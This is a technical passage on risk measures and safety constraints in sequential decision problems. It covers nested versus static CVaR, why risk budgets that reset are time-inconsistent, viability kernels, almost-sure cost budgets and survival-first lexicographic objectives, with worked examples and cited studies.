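| Entropic | Yes | No | Yes |
| CVaR | Yes | Yes | No |
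| Nested CVaR | No | Yes | Yes |

An entropic measure lies between the expectation, which doesn't account for risk, and the worst case, which doesn't account for probability. The lecture notes *DP for dynamic risk measures* (2026) point out that its assessments depend on the units. With γ = 1 and a cost that is either $0 or $1 with equal probability, the entropic risk is about 62 cents when measured in dollars. Measured in dimes, the cost is 0 or 10 and the risk is about 9.31 dimes, or 93 cents. Dividing γ by ten along with the change of units restores the first answer. However, an agent with a fixed γ still becomes more cautious, relative to the size of the gamble, as the stakes grow.

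Nested CVaR depends on more than the distribution of outcomes. When the agent learns something can change the measured risk, even if the agent can't act on the information. Suppose the agent loses 100 with probability 0.01, and α = 0.1. If it learns nothing until the loss occurs, the CVaR is −10. Suppose instead that a warning light first comes on with probability 0.1, and the loss occurs only after a warning, with probability 0.1. The distribution of outcomes is the same. But after a warning the one-step CVaR is −100, and at the start the worst tenth of cases consists entirely of warnings, so the nested CVaR is also −100, ten times worse than without the light.

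### Remote dangers and early surrender

Gagne and Dayan show how this sensitivity can affect an agent's choices. In their two-stage problem with α = 0.1, the agent at state A can accept a guaranteed −4 or move right and reach state B with probability 0.1. They extend the problem so that each action at B also has a 0.1 probability of leading to a state D. From D the agent moves to a state E with probability 0.1 and otherwise gets 0. At E the return is either 0 or −5. The probability of the −5 is 0.001 from B, which implies 0.1 from E and 0.0001 from A.

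Under the nested measure, E has a value of −5 because the worst tenth of its outcomes is −5. The worst tenth of outcomes at D is the move to E, so D also has a value of −5. By the same reasoning, so do B and the move right from A. The agent therefore accepts a certain loss of 4 to avoid a one-in-10,000 chance of losing 5.

The static CVaR of moving right hardly changes. If the agent plans to gamble at B and the original outcomes there keep nine-tenths of their probability, it falls from 0.7 to 0.625, and the −5 accounts for only 0.005 of this fall. The two measures respond differently because nested CVaR can reweight probabilities much further. With static CVaR, the imagined adversary may multiply the probability of a whole path by at most 1/α, which is 10 here. With nested CVaR, it may multiply by up to 10 at every step, so four steps allow a factor of 10,000, just enough to turn a probability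 of 0.0001 into certainty.

The gridworld shows a similar effect with less extreme numbers. At α = 0.18, the precommitted agent keeps heading for the goal on the right and the resetting agent turns back after a slip, while the nested agent heads left from the start and takes the −2. The nested agent is consistent because it never starts a journey it would later abandon, but it also never tries for the goal. Gagne and Dayan place the resetting agent between the other two in this problem.

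These comparisons give each agent the same α, but that does not make them equally cautious. A designer who finds the nested agent too cautious can raise its α. Nested CVaR is also not always extreme. When the lecture notes apply it to a shop that orders stock against demand averaging 20 units, greater risk aversion raises the ordering threshold only slightly.

Nested CVaR can even be the more lenient of the two when the danger is failure itself. Let the loss be 1 if the agent fails and 0 if it survives, and let step i carry a failure probability p_i below α, whatever has happened before. The worst fraction α of outcomes at that step consists of failure, with probability p_i, and survival to face the later risk, with probability α − p_i. If f_i is the nested risk from step i on, then

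f_i = ( p_i + (α − p_i) · f_{i+1} ) / α, so 1 − f_i = (1 − p_i/α) · (1 − f_{i+1}).

The nested measure thus multiplies each step's failure probability by 1/α and then combines the steps in the usual way. With α = 0.1 and ten steps at 0.01 each, the true failure probability is about 0.096. The static CVaR of the loss is 0.096/0.1, or about 0.96, while the nested CVaR is 1 − 0.9^10, or about 0.65. In the extended tree, failure required one unlikely event after another, which the adversary could bring about because it had a fresh allowance at each step. Here one bad step causes failure, so the static adversary can use its whole allowance on the paths that contain one.

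### How far apart the two measures can be

Iancu and colleagues show that a nested measure can be less or more conservative than a static one, although managers they spoke to expected nested measures to be "overly conservative" because they take extreme cases of extreme cases. In one of their examples, with α = 3/4, sixteen equally likely outcomes fall into four groups of four, and the agent learns the group before the outcome. Each return is either −1 or 8. If two groups contain only −1s and the other two contain two of each return, the static CVaR is −1 and the nested CVaR is 0. If three groups contain three −1s and one 8 and the fourth contains only 8s, the static CVaR is 1.25 and the nested CVaR is −1.

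They also work out when one measure is always at least as high as the other. For costs, where a higher CVaR means more risk, let the nested measure use a tail of α_1 at the first step and α_2 at the second, and let α be the tail of the static measure. The nested risk never exceeds the static risk, whatever the costs, if

α_1 · α_2 ≥ α.

This condition arises because the adversary can multiply a path's probability by up to 1/(α_1 · α_2) under the nested measure and by up to 1/α under the static measure. Using the same α throughout violates the condition because α² is smaller than α.

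When the condition fails, the nested measure can overstate the static risk of a non-negative cost by up to a factor of α/(α_1 · α_2). With all three tails at 0.1, this factor is 10, and the warning-light example reaches it. In longer problems, the denominator is the product of the tails at every step, so four steps with every tail at 0.1 allow a factor of up to 1,000.

A designer may instead want a consistent measure that never understates the static risk. Iancu and colleagues identify the least cautious coherent measure of this kind. It must use the worst case at every state that the process reaches with probability 1 − α or less. For α = 0.05, that means every state with a probability of 0.95 or less, which in most problems is nearly every state after the first step. In the up-and-down example, a consistent measure must let the unknown probability be 0.4 in one state and 0.6 in another,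 even though the agent knows that it is the same everywhere. This raises the risk at the start from 48 to 60.

Approximating static CVaR from below works better, at least over two steps, where Iancu and colleagues find that the best lower bound is always closer than the best upper bound. With 100 equally likely outcomes at each of two steps and α = 0.01, the closest lower bound uses a tail of 0.1 at each step, but it can still understate the risk by a factor of ten. For example, if a loss of 1 falls on every outcome in one first-step branch, which has a probability of 0.01, the static CVaR is 1 and the nested CVaR is 0.1. A designer who wants to limit static tail risk would therefore have to allow for that factor or accept a measure that uses the worst case almost everywhere.

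### A consistent measure is not enough for a constraint

All the guarantees so far hold when the agent optimises a risk measure, but not when it must keep risk within a limit, as the "squander or save" lottery showed for a limit on an expectation.

A nested CVaR limit has the same problem. Suppose the process enters one of two equally likely branches. In the first, the agent can work, which earns 10 and causes damage of 5, or stop, which earns nothing and causes no damage. In the second, it suffers damage of 1 whatever it does. The nested CVaR of the damage, with α = 2/3, must not exceed 4. If the agent plans to work in the first branch, the worst two-thirds of the probability consists of damage of 5 with probability 1/2 and damage of 1 with probability 1/6, so the CVaR is 4 and the plan meets the limit. Once the agent is in the first branch, working causes damage of 5 for certain. If it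 applies the limit of 4 again, it has to stop and give up the 10.

Monotonicity does not help here. It ensures that a less risky continuation never makes the whole plan riskier, but the agent is looking for the continuation with the highest reward, and which continuations it may consider depends on the limit in that branch. Chow and Pavone therefore carry the limit forward, using the dynamic programming that earlier divided a failure budget among branches. If b is the current limit, d the damage at this step and ρ the one-step measure, the next limits b(x′) must satisfy

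d + ρ(b(x′)) ≤ b.

In the example, the limits are 5 in the first branch and 1 in the second, and the agent that reaches the first branch works as planned.

Using nested risk to let the agent ignore the branches it did not enter achieves little here. The first branch can have a limit of 5 only because the damage in the second is as low as 1, so the agent's choice again depends on a state it can no longer reach. Moving the risk from the constraint into the objective would avoid this, but the designer would then have to choose how heavily to penalize failure and would lose the explicit cap. The worst-case measure is an exception. When ρ is the maximum and there is no damage at the current step, the condition on the next limits becomes b(x′) ≤ b for every x′, so each branch can have the whole limit whatever happens in the others.

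## Why a guarantee of survival from every state stays consistent

A worst-case limit on failure requires the agent to survive with certainty, which is the state-wise survival constraint. A CVaR limit on failure approaches the same constraint as its tail probability goes to zero.

This constraint sets the risk budget to zero, so the agent has no budget to track. In exchange, the agent gives up every reward that carries any risk of failure, however small.

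### A budget of zero cannot be spent, saved or reset

Suppose a plan has failure probability zero from the start. As before, P(F) is the sum of P(h) · P(F, given h) over the histories h up to time t. No term is negative, so the sum is zero only if every term is zero. Therefore P(F, given h) = 0 for every history h with positive probability.

Under a budget δ, the failure probability after a history h can be as high as δ/P(h), so rare histories can carry large risks. When δ = 0, this bound is zero however rare the history is. An agent's later budget is then zero whether it resets the budget or carries the remainder forward, so it faces the same problem either way.

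For a plan to stay optimal when the agent solves the problem again, the rest of the plan must meet the later limit, and any other continuation that meets that limit must also be acceptable as part of the original plan. The damaged agent's plan failed the first condition, because continuing had a failure probability of 0.5, above the reset limit of 0.10. The two-period agent's plan failed the second, because a second risky action met the reset limit but raised the total risk to 0.19. When the limit is zero, both conditions hold. The rest of the plan has zero failure probability, and replacing it in one branch with another continuation that has zero failure probability leaves the total at zero. Bellman's argument then works as it does without a constraint.

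A risk budget strictly between zero and one is not safe to reset in general, because a single reset can raise the total risk above the budget, as in the two-period example. A budget of one imposes no limit, so zero is the only real limit that is safe to reset in every problem. Similarly, the uniqueness theorem ruled out every coherent measure except the expectation and the worst case.

If the state can take a continuum of values, each history may have probability zero. The argument then shows that the agent cannot fail after any history outside a set of total probability zero. The argument also works for a model that lists the allowed disturbances without giving them probabilities. If some allowed sequence led to failure from the agent's current state, the disturbances so far followed by that sequence would have led to failure from the start.

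The proof does not cover histories that the plan rules out. A mistake or an operator's intervention may still put the agent in such a history, and the agent then needs a rule that depends on its state and not on the plan.

### The viability kernel

Jean-Pierre Aubin developed viability theory, the study of how a system can stay within given bounds forever. Its central object is the viability kernel, which *A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines as the set of states from which some policy can keep the agent out of the failure set forever, whatever disturbances an adversary chooses. Wang and Zhang (2026) give a version for random transitions in *Monotone Viability Learning for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning*.

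One can compute the kernel by working backwards. Let K_0 be the set of all states that are not failures. For any set K, let Pre(K) be the set of states from which some action leads into K with probability 1. Then

K_{k+1} = K_k ∩ Pre(K_k).

K_1 contains the states from which the agent can be sure of surviving one more step, and K_k contains those from which it can be sure of surviving k more steps. Each round can only remove states, so if there are finitely many states, the set eventually stops changing. The final set is the kernel.

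If the agent has finitely many actions, one policy can keep it alive forever from every state that remains. For each k, some action keeps the agent in K_k. The action might differ from one k to the next, but an action that works for one k also works for every smaller k. Since there are only finitely many actions, at least one must work for all k. Wang and Zhang prove the same for continuous states and actions, provided that K_0 is a closed set, the set of actions is closed and bounded, and the transition probabilities vary continuously with the state and action.

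*Viability of Future Actions* (2025) describes the kernel as the largest set within which a controller can always find another safe action. It adds that any state outside the kernel leads to failure in finite time, which is true of deterministic systems. But with random transitions, a state is outside the kernel if every policy has some chance of failing from it, even if that chance is one in a million.

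The recursion depends only on whether a transition is possible, not on how probable it is, so it avoids one weakness of the methods that carry a budget. With those methods, an agent that recorded a risk of 0.08 as 0.04 ended up with too much budget left. Here the same error makes no difference, because the action is forbidden at either value. The agent can still go wrong by treating a possible transition as impossible.

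Most algorithms for computing the kernel over continuous states divide the state space into a grid. According to *A Quantitative Approach to Reach-Avoid Reachability Analysis for Discrete-Time Nonlinear Control Systems* (2025), the resulting set matches the true kernel only as the grid becomes infinitely fine, and on any actual grid it may include unsafe states. The paper's method avoids this by overestimating, at any grid resolution, the set of states from which failure is unavoidable.

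### From a set of states to a list of actions

Once the designer knows the kernel K, the constraint reduces to a list of permitted actions for each state:

A(x) = the actions that lead from x into K with probability 1.

Every state in K has at least one permitted action, and an agent that starts in K and takes only permitted actions never leaves it. The agent can then solve the ordinary Bellman equation, maximizing over the permitted actions A(x) instead of all actions. The solution depends only on the date and the state, so the agent doesn't need to store a remaining budget, a threshold or a risk level. A controller that takes over halfway can look up the same list of permitted actions.

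Forbidding actions that lead directly to failure isn't enough, because some safe states inevitably lead to failure, as *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes. *Cone-Constrained Safe Policy Learning With Finite-Step Improvement Guarantees* (2026) likewise distinguishes the states that are safe at present from the smaller set from which a policy stays safe.

Wang and Zhang's test problem shows why. A car moves at a constant speed of 1 and can turn by at most 1 radian per unit of time, so its tightest turning circle has a radius of 1. It has to avoid a round obstacle with a radius of 0.8. If the car is heading straight for the obstacle's centre, it can turn away only if its turning circle clears the obstacle, so the centres of the two circles must be at least 1.8 apart. The car must therefore start turning at least √(1.8² − 1²), or about 1.50, from the obstacle's centre,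 which is about 0.70 from its edge. A car on this course that is 0.5 from the edge has not yet crashed, but it can no longer avoid crashing. If the rule forbade only collisions, the car could drive into this zone, and by the time the rule applied, no permitted action would be left.

The list can lower the agent's return. In the two-period example, it removes the risky action from both periods, so the return falls from 1.1 to 0. The damaged agent still has to abort, as it did after a reset, but it now plans to do so from the start. In the "squander or save" lottery, even saving carries a risk of bankruptcy, so no state is in the kernel and the constraint can't help the agent choose.

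### An agent with five energy levels

An agent has an energy level from 0 to 4 and dies at 0. At each step it either feeds or explores. Feeding adds one unit of energy, up to 4, and gives no reward. Exploring gives a reward of 1 and uses one unit of energy with probability 0.9 or two units with probability 0.1.

| Level | Level after feeding | Level after exploring | Exploring permitted |
|---|---|---|---|
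| 1 | 2 | 0 | No |
| 2 | 3 | 1, or 0 with probability 0.1 | No |
| 3 | 4 | 2, or 1 with probability 0.1 | Yes |
| 4 | 4 | 3, or 2 with probability 0.1 | Yes |

K_0 contains levels 1 to 4. Feeding at any of these levels keeps the agent alive, so the first round of the recursion removes none of them and the kernel is K_0. The agent may feed at all four levels but explore only at levels 3 and 4.

Suppose the agent explores whenever it is allowed to and feeds otherwise. After exploring at level 3, it needs one feeding step with probability 0.9 and two with probability 0.1 to return to level 3. A full cycle takes 1 + 1.1 = 2.1 steps on average and earns 1, or about 0.476 per step. No policy that survives forever can do better in the long run, because each exploration uses 1.1 units on average and each feeding step restores at most one.

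Suppose an agent looks only one step ahead and limits its probability of death to δ = 0.10 at each step. At level 1 it feeds, because exploring would certainly kill it. At level 2 it explores, because the probability of death is 0.10, which is within the limit. If it survives, it is at level 1, feeds, returns to level 2 and explores again, because the limit applies anew to each step.

The agent that resets its budget earns 0.5 a step while it is alive, about 5 per cent more than the careful agent. Once it reaches level 2, it explores there only ten times on average, including the time that kills it, so its expected total from then on is 10. The careful agent earns that much in about 21 steps and then keeps earning. Starting from level 2, the agent that resets its budget must survive 50 explorations to be alive after 100 steps, which has a probability of 0.9^50, or about 0.005.

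Suppose we change the example so that level 1 is a dead end, where the agent is too weak to feed and dies at the next step whatever it does. The first round of the recursion now removes level 1. From level 2 the agent can still feed and reach level 3, so the kernel is levels 2 to 4. Exploring at level 3 is no longer permitted, because it leads to level 1 with probability 0.1. A rule that forbade only actions leading directly to death would still allow it. The careful agent must now keep its energy one unit higher and explore only at level 4, but its average reward is still about 0.476 a step, because it loses the same amount of energy per exploration and never wastes any food.

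### Limits that hold on every run

The idea that certainty restores consistency appeared in operations research before the current work on learning agents. Ross and Varadarajan studied it in their 1989 paper *Markov Decision Processes with Sample Path Constraints*, which considers a process that earns rewards and incurs costs at each step, forever. The usual constraint limits the expected long-run average cost. Theirs requires that average to stay below the limit with probability one, so a low-cost run cannot offset a high-cost one. The two constraints agree for some classes of problem but have different optimal policies in many others.

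In *On constrained Markov decision processes*, Haviv showed that sample-path limits, unlike limits on expected frequencies, do not violate Bellman's principle. In his example, an agent under a sample-path limit never finds at y that a forbidden action has become allowed. With a limit of 0.125 on every run, no policy is acceptable from x, because half the runs never reach y and spend 0.2 of their time in bad states whatever the agent plans. With a limit of 0.2, action b is acceptable from x and remains acceptable at y.

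Nothing that happens in a finite time changes a long-run average, so after any history, the limit on the rest of the run is the same as the limit on the whole run. The survival constraint is a special case of such a limit. Suppose the agent receives a penalty of 1 at every step from failure onward. The long-run average penalty is then 1 on every run that fails and 0 on every other run. Limiting its expected value to δ gives the chance constraint P(F) ≤ δ. Applying the same limit to every run, for any δ below 1, means that the agent must never fail.

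Ross and Varadarajan later extended their results to processes that can end up in separate groups of states. *Multichain Markov Decision Processes with a Sample Path Constraint* proves that if any policy meets the limit, some policy that uses only the current state also meets it and comes arbitrarily close to the best reward.

Chow and Pavone accept that constraints on every history are consistent, but object that the known conditions for consistency either cover only a small class of problems or take exponential time to check. The objection about time holds when the constraint depends on the whole history, since the number of histories grows exponentially. It doesn't apply to failure states in a model with a manageable number of states, because the recursion for the kernel checks states rather than histories. The objection about scope still holds, because many problems have no policy that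 is certain to survive.

### Cost budgets that hold with certainty

In reinforcement learning, such constraints are usually called "almost sure", meaning that they hold with probability one. Many of the methods still use a budget, but for cost or damage rather than probability.

The simplest case allows no damage, so the agent has no damage budget to track. *Assured RL* (Castellano, Bazerque and Mallada, 2020) gives the agent a damage signal in addition to its reward. The algorithm learns which actions are unsafe in each state without using the reward, and it can be added to standard methods such as Q-learning.

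Castellano, Min and colleagues (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning with Almost Sure Constraints*, allow up to Δ units of damage in each run. In their example, going left earns 1 and does one unit of damage, and going right ends the run. If Δ = 5, the best policy is to go left five times and then right. A policy that depends only on the current state cannot do this because the state is the same each time, so the agent has to keep track of how much more damage is allowed. If it reset this allowance to 5 after using it up, it would go left another five times and exceed the limit.

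If the limit of 5 applies to the expected damage instead, the best policy that uses only the current state goes left with probability 5/6 at each step. About a third of its runs do more than 5 units of damage, since (5/6)^6 is about 0.33.

The agent finds the remaining damage by counting the damage that has already happened, so this quantity, unlike a remaining failure probability, does not depend on a risk model or on branches that did not occur. This meets the objection that the agent's choice should not depend on states it can no longer reach. In the augmented state space, any state where damage exceeds Δ is another failure state, so the zero-probability proof applies to it.

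Castellano and colleagues also compute the smallest budget that makes an action safe:

k(x, u) = max over possible x′ of [ damage on the way to x′ + min over u′ of k(x′, u′) ].

The agent may take an action only if its remaining budget is at least k. With Δ = 0, it may take only actions with k = 0, and it no longer has a budget to track.

To learn k, the agent needs to know only which transitions are possible. If every possible transition has a probability of at least μ, then

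N = (1/μ) · log(2 · S² · A / η)

tries of each action in each state are enough to see all of them with probability at least 1 − η, where S is the number of states and A the number of actions. For the energy example, with μ = 0.1 and η = 0.01, this is 93 tries. They have to take place in a simulator, because exploring at low energy is fatal. The weak point is μ. If exploring also had a one-in-10,000 chance of costing three units, 93 tries would reveal it less than 1 per cent of the time, and the agent would go on exploring at level 3 in the belief that it was safe.

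McMahan and Zhu (2023), in *Anytime-Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, require the total cost so far to stay within a budget at every moment. Their example is a car's fuel tank, where refuelling counts as a negative cost. They object to limits on averages because "a car cannot run on expected or future gas". Their agent adds the total cost so far to its state and takes an action only if no possible cost would push the total over the budget. This leaves an ordinary problem without constraints, which any standard method can solve.

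If the agent checks only the next cost, it may reach a position from which it cannot continue within the budget. The check is exact if a zero-cost action is always available. Otherwise, the planning step has to find such positions and avoid them.

Randomising never helps under this constraint. Every action that a randomised policy might take is already safe, so the agent can instead always take the most valuable one. Under a chance constraint, by contrast, the best plan for the lottery required tossing a biased coin.

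Policies are harder to compute under a cost budget than under a plain survival constraint. If the agent may take one item at each step, with the item's value as the reward and its weight as the cost, then maximizing reward within the budget is the knapsack problem, which is NP-hard. With two or more budgets, even finding a policy that stays within all of them is NP-hard. McMahan and Zhu show that the problem becomes manageable if the costs can be written with only a few digits, or if the agent may exceed its budget by a small amount.

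Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues (2022), in *Sauté RL*, also add the remaining cost budget to the state, and they make the task cost infinite once the budget falls below zero. They prove that a policy with a finite expected cost in this new problem stays within the budget with probability one.

A learning algorithm cannot use an infinite cost, so Sootla and colleagues replace it with a large finite penalty n. This weakens the guarantee, because an agent that minimises expected cost will accept a probability p of incurring the penalty if it gains more than p times n. They prove that the optimal values approach those of the exact problem as n grows. In a double-pendulum balancing task, however, raising n from 0 to 100 reduced the number of runs with unusually high safety costs, but values of 10,000 and 100,000 produced more of them. Sootla and colleagues attribute this to numerical problems.

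The method was tested with three standard learning algorithms on a pendulum that had to swing up while avoiding a range of angles. Every evaluated run stayed within the budget, whereas methods that limit the average cost had runs that exceeded it. Each algorithm was trained five times, with 100 evaluation runs per training, for a total of 500 runs per algorithm. If these 500 runs are treated as independent, the absence of violations is still compatible with a violation probability of up to about 0.6 per cent. On harder navigation tasks, a few runs exceeded the budget. The method does not prevent violations during training.

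Yu, Bae and Lee (2026), in *Learning Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward CMDPs via State Augmentation*, carry a similar running total but use a penalty that grows only gradually. This lets them bound the total violation after T steps by a quantity that grows like √T, apart from logarithmic factors, so the average violation per step falls towards zero. This works well for a limit on power use or delay, where later savings can make up for early excess, but it does not protect against a failure that can happen only once.

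### Learning the kernel from recorded data

Wang and Zhang learn the kernel, so their agent does not track a budget. Their method, MoViL, uses only recorded data and follows the backward recursion one round at a time. In round k, a recorded transition counts as a success if it involved no violation and led to a state that the previous round kept. MoViL then trains a neural network to predict the probability of success from the state, and removes states where that probability is too low.

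If the method removes a state by mistake, that state never returns, and its loss may cause the removal of others. A state kept by mistake may still drop out in a later round. To limit mistaken removals, the method always keeps a state from which the records show k safe steps in a row. In a deterministic system, such a record proves that the state belongs to K_k.

On the car problem, Wang and Zhang compared the learned set with a reference solution computed on a fine grid.

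| Method | Unsafe states labelled safe | Safe states labelled unsafe | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| MoViL | 0.42% | 0.62% | 46 seconds |
| FVI, which knows the dynamics | 0.21% | 0.91% | 2,985 seconds |
| FISOR, which uses the same data | 0.00% | 5.52% | 84 seconds |

MoViL's set overlaps most with the reference. But the first column matters most for a guarantee of survival, and FISOR did best there because it never labelled an unsafe state as safe. In doing so, it also labelled about one in eighteen of the safe states as unsafe.

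Wang and Zhang also ran MoViL on 17 simulated robot and driving tasks. It met the cost limit of 10 per episode on all of them, with average costs of about 0.4 for the robots and 0.3 for the cars. These averages were the lowest among the seven methods compared, but the theory concerns policies that never incur any cost. One reason the agent still incurs some may be that when its preferred action fails the safety check, it takes whichever of ten candidate actions has the lowest predicted cost, even if that action also fails.

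The check accepts an action if its estimated probability of a safe continuation is at least 0.99. In a deterministic system, this threshold allows for errors in the network. With random transitions, it would also allow a new 1 per cent risk at every step, and the total risk over 100 steps could reach 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63 per cent. The theorem that the method recovers the true kernel assumes deterministic transitions.

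*Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning* defines a state as viable if some policy can keep the agent safe for the next T steps with probability 1 − δ. The tolerance δ makes this a chance constraint, despite the term "viable", and applying the same δ from every state amounts to resetting the risk budget.

### What has to stay the same

The proof compares two versions of one problem, so the failure states must be the same in both. If an operator decides halfway through the episode that energy level 1 is also unacceptable, the agent has to stop exploring at level 3. The agent now has a new problem, so its change of plan isn't due to an inconsistency in the old limit.

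The set of possible disturbances also must not grow. If the agent discovers that exploring can lower its level by three units, then exploring at level 3 could kill it, so the old list of permitted actions was wrong. In other problems, the agent might find that its present state is no longer in the kernel. If the agent instead learns that some disturbance cannot happen, everything that was safe remains safe, and more actions may be permitted.

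A subtler problem arises if the model limits the total number of disturbances. Suppose a ship's model allows at most two storms in a season. After one storm, only one more can come, so the state has to include the number of storms so far. If the ship's controller recomputes the kernel halfway through the season and again allows for two storms, it may abandon a route that was safe all along. This is also a budget reset, but the budget is the number of storms allowed. The controller can avoid it by counting storms or by assuming from the start that a storm may come at any step. The second option is simpler but more cautious.

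Finally, the objective must also be time-consistent, because the agent uses it to choose among the actions that the survival constraint permits. In Gagne and Dayan's two-stage example, no outcome is fatal, so the constraint permits every action. An agent that maximises CVaR with α = 0.1 still plans to gamble at B and then refuses when it gets there. Hyperbolic discounting also causes this kind of inconsistency.

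The threshold method for CVaR still works if the agent minimises its expected shortfall over the permitted actions only. The agent then has to remember a threshold for its return, but it doesn't have to remember anything to ensure its survival. If it loses the threshold in a restart, it may choose a worse gamble than it had planned, but it will still choose only actions that cannot kill it.

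## What can be done when survival cannot be guaranteed

An agent can meet the survival constraint only from a state in the viability kernel, and in many realistic models the kernel is empty. This is the strongest objection to the constraint, because a constraint that no policy can satisfy gives no reason to prefer a small risk to a large one.

### Empty kernels and rare disasters

Abate, Prandini and colleagues (2008) study a controller meant to keep several rooms within a set temperature range while running only one heater at a time, in *Probabilistic Reachability and Safety for Controlled Discrete Time Stochastic Hybrid Systems*. At every step, a Gaussian disturbance changes each room's temperature. Because the disturbance is unbounded, any room may leave the range at the next step, whichever heater is on. The first round of the kernel recursion therefore removes every state.

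The kernel can also be empty when disturbances are small. *Stochastic viability and dynamic programming* (Doyen and De Lara, 2010) gives an example in which the safe states are −1, 0 and 1. At each step the agent must move one unit up or down, and a disturbance then adds a unit in either direction with probability p each. From −1 or 1, the agent can move to 0, and no disturbance can then carry it out of the safe states. From 0, it must move to −1 or 1, and a disturbance in the same direction takes it out. The first round of the recursion therefore removes 0, and the second removes −1 and 1, because the agent usually lands on 0 from there. The kernel is empty for every p above zero.

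Even when the kernel isn't empty, the constraint may forbid every useful action. In the example with five energy levels, suppose exploring has a one-in-a-million chance of using four units of energy. Exploring can now kill the agent at any level, so the constraint forbids it everywhere. Feeding is still safe and the kernel still contains levels 1 to 4, but the agent's reward falls from about 0.476 per step to zero. Under the old rule, it would have explored about a million times, on average, before such an accident killed it.

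A designer can avoid both problems by leaving extreme disturbances out of the model, for example by treating any Gaussian disturbance beyond four standard deviations as impossible. The probability of a disturbance exceeding that bound is about 0.00006 per step, or about 6 per cent over 1,000 steps. The resulting "guarantee" of survival depends on the designer's decision to accept a small risk at every step.

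### A cap on the risk of each step

The designer can instead state the accepted risk openly, as a cap ε on the probability of failure at the next step. In each state, the agent may choose from

A_ε(x) = the actions that cause failure at the next step with probability at most ε.

It then solves the ordinary Bellman equation over these actions. The list of allowed actions depends only on the current state, so an agent that replans with the same ε faces the same caps its original plan assumed and keeps that plan. Resetting a budget for the whole episode is different because the original plan did not allow for later resets.

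The total risk still compounds, as it does with repeated resets, and can reach 1 − (1 − ε)^N over N steps. With ε = 0.001 and N = 1,000, this is about 0.63. To keep the total at 0.05 over 1,000 steps, ε has to be about 0.00005.

A cap this low can sacrifice a lot of return, because it forbids an action with a failure probability of 0.001 even if the agent would take it only once in the episode. In the two-period example, a cap of about 0.051 per period keeps the total within 0.10, but it rules out the risky action, so the return is 0 instead of 1.1. A cap that varies by date can do better. With 0.10 in period one and 0 in period two, the agent follows the original plan. As with risk allocation, however, the designer has to know in advance when risk will be worth taking, and the agent can't carry unused risk into later periods.

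The cap also works only if every state the agent may reach has at least one permitted action. An unavoidable hazard of 0.002 per step leaves no permitted action when ε is 0.001. The agent may also enter a dead end, like the car that has not yet crashed but can no longer turn away from the obstacle. The designer could require each action to keep the agent within a chosen set of states with probability at least 1 − ε. The agent may still leave that set without dying, and it then needs another rule.

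### Survival first, return second

Abate and colleagues' approach always provides an action. Their controller maximises the probability of staying within the safe range until a fixed end time N. Let S_t(x) be the highest probability of surviving from state x at time t until N. It is 0 in a failure state. For any other state,

S_N(x) = 1;

S_t(x) = max over u of E[S_{t+1}(x′)].

They call a policy that achieves these probabilities *maximally safe* and show that one always exists if the agent has finitely many actions.

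Several actions may achieve the maximum, which leaves room for a second objective. If B_t(x) is the set of actions that do so, the agent can choose among them by expected return:

V_t(x) = max over u in B_t(x) of E[r_t + V_{t+1}(x′)].

The probability of survival is an expectation, so Bellman's principle applies to the first stage. A policy therefore maximises this probability only if it chooses from B_t(x) in every state it may reach. This reduces the survival requirement to a list of allowed actions for each state and date, and the second stage is an ordinary optimisation problem restricted to those actions. An agent that solves both stages again later finds the same lists.

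Busatto-Gaston, Chakraborty and colleagues (2023), in *Bi-Objective Lexicographic Optimization in Markov Decision Processes with Related Objectives*, use the same two stages for an agent whose first priority is to stay safe forever and whose second is to maximise its average reward along safe paths. They delete every action that lowers the best survival probability and prove that the remaining model contains exactly the policies that maximise that probability. Existing software can solve each stage, in time polynomial in the model's size.

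Experiments by Busatto-Gaston and colleagues show how much the second objective can matter. A robot crosses a slippery frozen lake with holes in the ice to reach a target. One standard program found a policy with the highest probability of success that took 345 steps on average, while another policy with the same probability took 34. Deleting actions is less exact for reaching a target than for staying safe, because an action such as standing still may preserve the best chance of arriving without bringing the robot closer. The researchers avoid this problem by minimising the expected number of steps in the second stage.

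The order of the objectives has to suit the purpose. *Stochastic Games with Lexicographic Reachability-Safety Objectives* (2020) gives an example in which reaching a target comes first and safety second, so the player considers safety only when choosing among the strategies most likely to reach the target.

An agent that ranks its objectives may still need memory. In *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Stochastic Shortest Path with Mixed Max-Sum Costs*, Zhang, Muhammetkulyyev and colleagues (2025) show that the usual Bellman equations fail on the original states when an agent minimises the largest cost it incurs in any single step, so they add the largest cost so far to the state. Abate and colleagues similarly describe failure as the maximum over time of a variable that is 1 in an unsafe state and 0 elsewhere. Here the agent needs no extra memory, because the maximum is 0 until the agent fails,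 and after that its actions cannot change the outcome.

If survival is certain from the agent's current state, the maximally safe actions are those that keep it certain, so the agent behaves as it would under the state-wise constraint. When survival is uncertain, the agent can still follow the rule by choosing a maximally safe action. In Doyen and De Lara's example, the agent must move back to 0 from either edge.

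The agent may still give up a large reward for a tiny improvement in survival. Suppose every step in the energy example, including feeding, carries a one-in-a-million risk of a fatal accident, and exploring adds another one in a million. The kernel is then empty. An agent that puts survival first feeds at every step and earns nothing, because feeding is always slightly safer.

A tolerance τ can soften the rule. The agent may take any action for which

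E[S_{t+1}(x′)] ≥ (1 − τ) · S_t(x).

The action with the highest survival probability always passes this test, so the agent always has a permitted action. The agent also doesn't need to keep a record of past risk. After N steps, its survival probability is at least (1 − τ)^N times the best possible, which is at least 95 per cent of the best possible when τ = 0.00005 and N = 1,000. In the energy example, the test lets the agent explore at levels 3 and 4 but not at level 2, where exploring reduces the survival probability by about a tenth. The tolerance applies only to avoidable risk, so an unavoidable hazard doesn't use it up. Like the cap ε, it can still forbid a worthwhile risk that the agent would take only once.

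Over an infinite horizon, a fixed unavoidable hazard at every step reduces the chance of surviving forever to zero under every policy. All actions then have the same chance of survival, so the agent chooses by return alone. The same happens in a dead end, which *Stochastic Shortest Path Problem with Failure Probability* (2024) defines as a state from which no policy has any chance of reaching the goal. An agent that puts survival above everything else may therefore become completely reckless once it has no chance of surviving.

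A finite horizon avoids the tie over survival, but the end date has to stay fixed. An agent that always maximises its chance of surviving the next ten steps may keep staying in a shelter that is safe for that long, even though its supplies will eventually run out and it should have left while it could. Moving the end date gives the agent a new problem at every step, so the argument for consistency no longer applies.

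### States from which survival is likely enough

Doyen and De Lara use the same probabilities to define a *stochastic viability kernel*. For a required survival probability β, the kernel at time t contains the states with

S_t(x) ≥ β.

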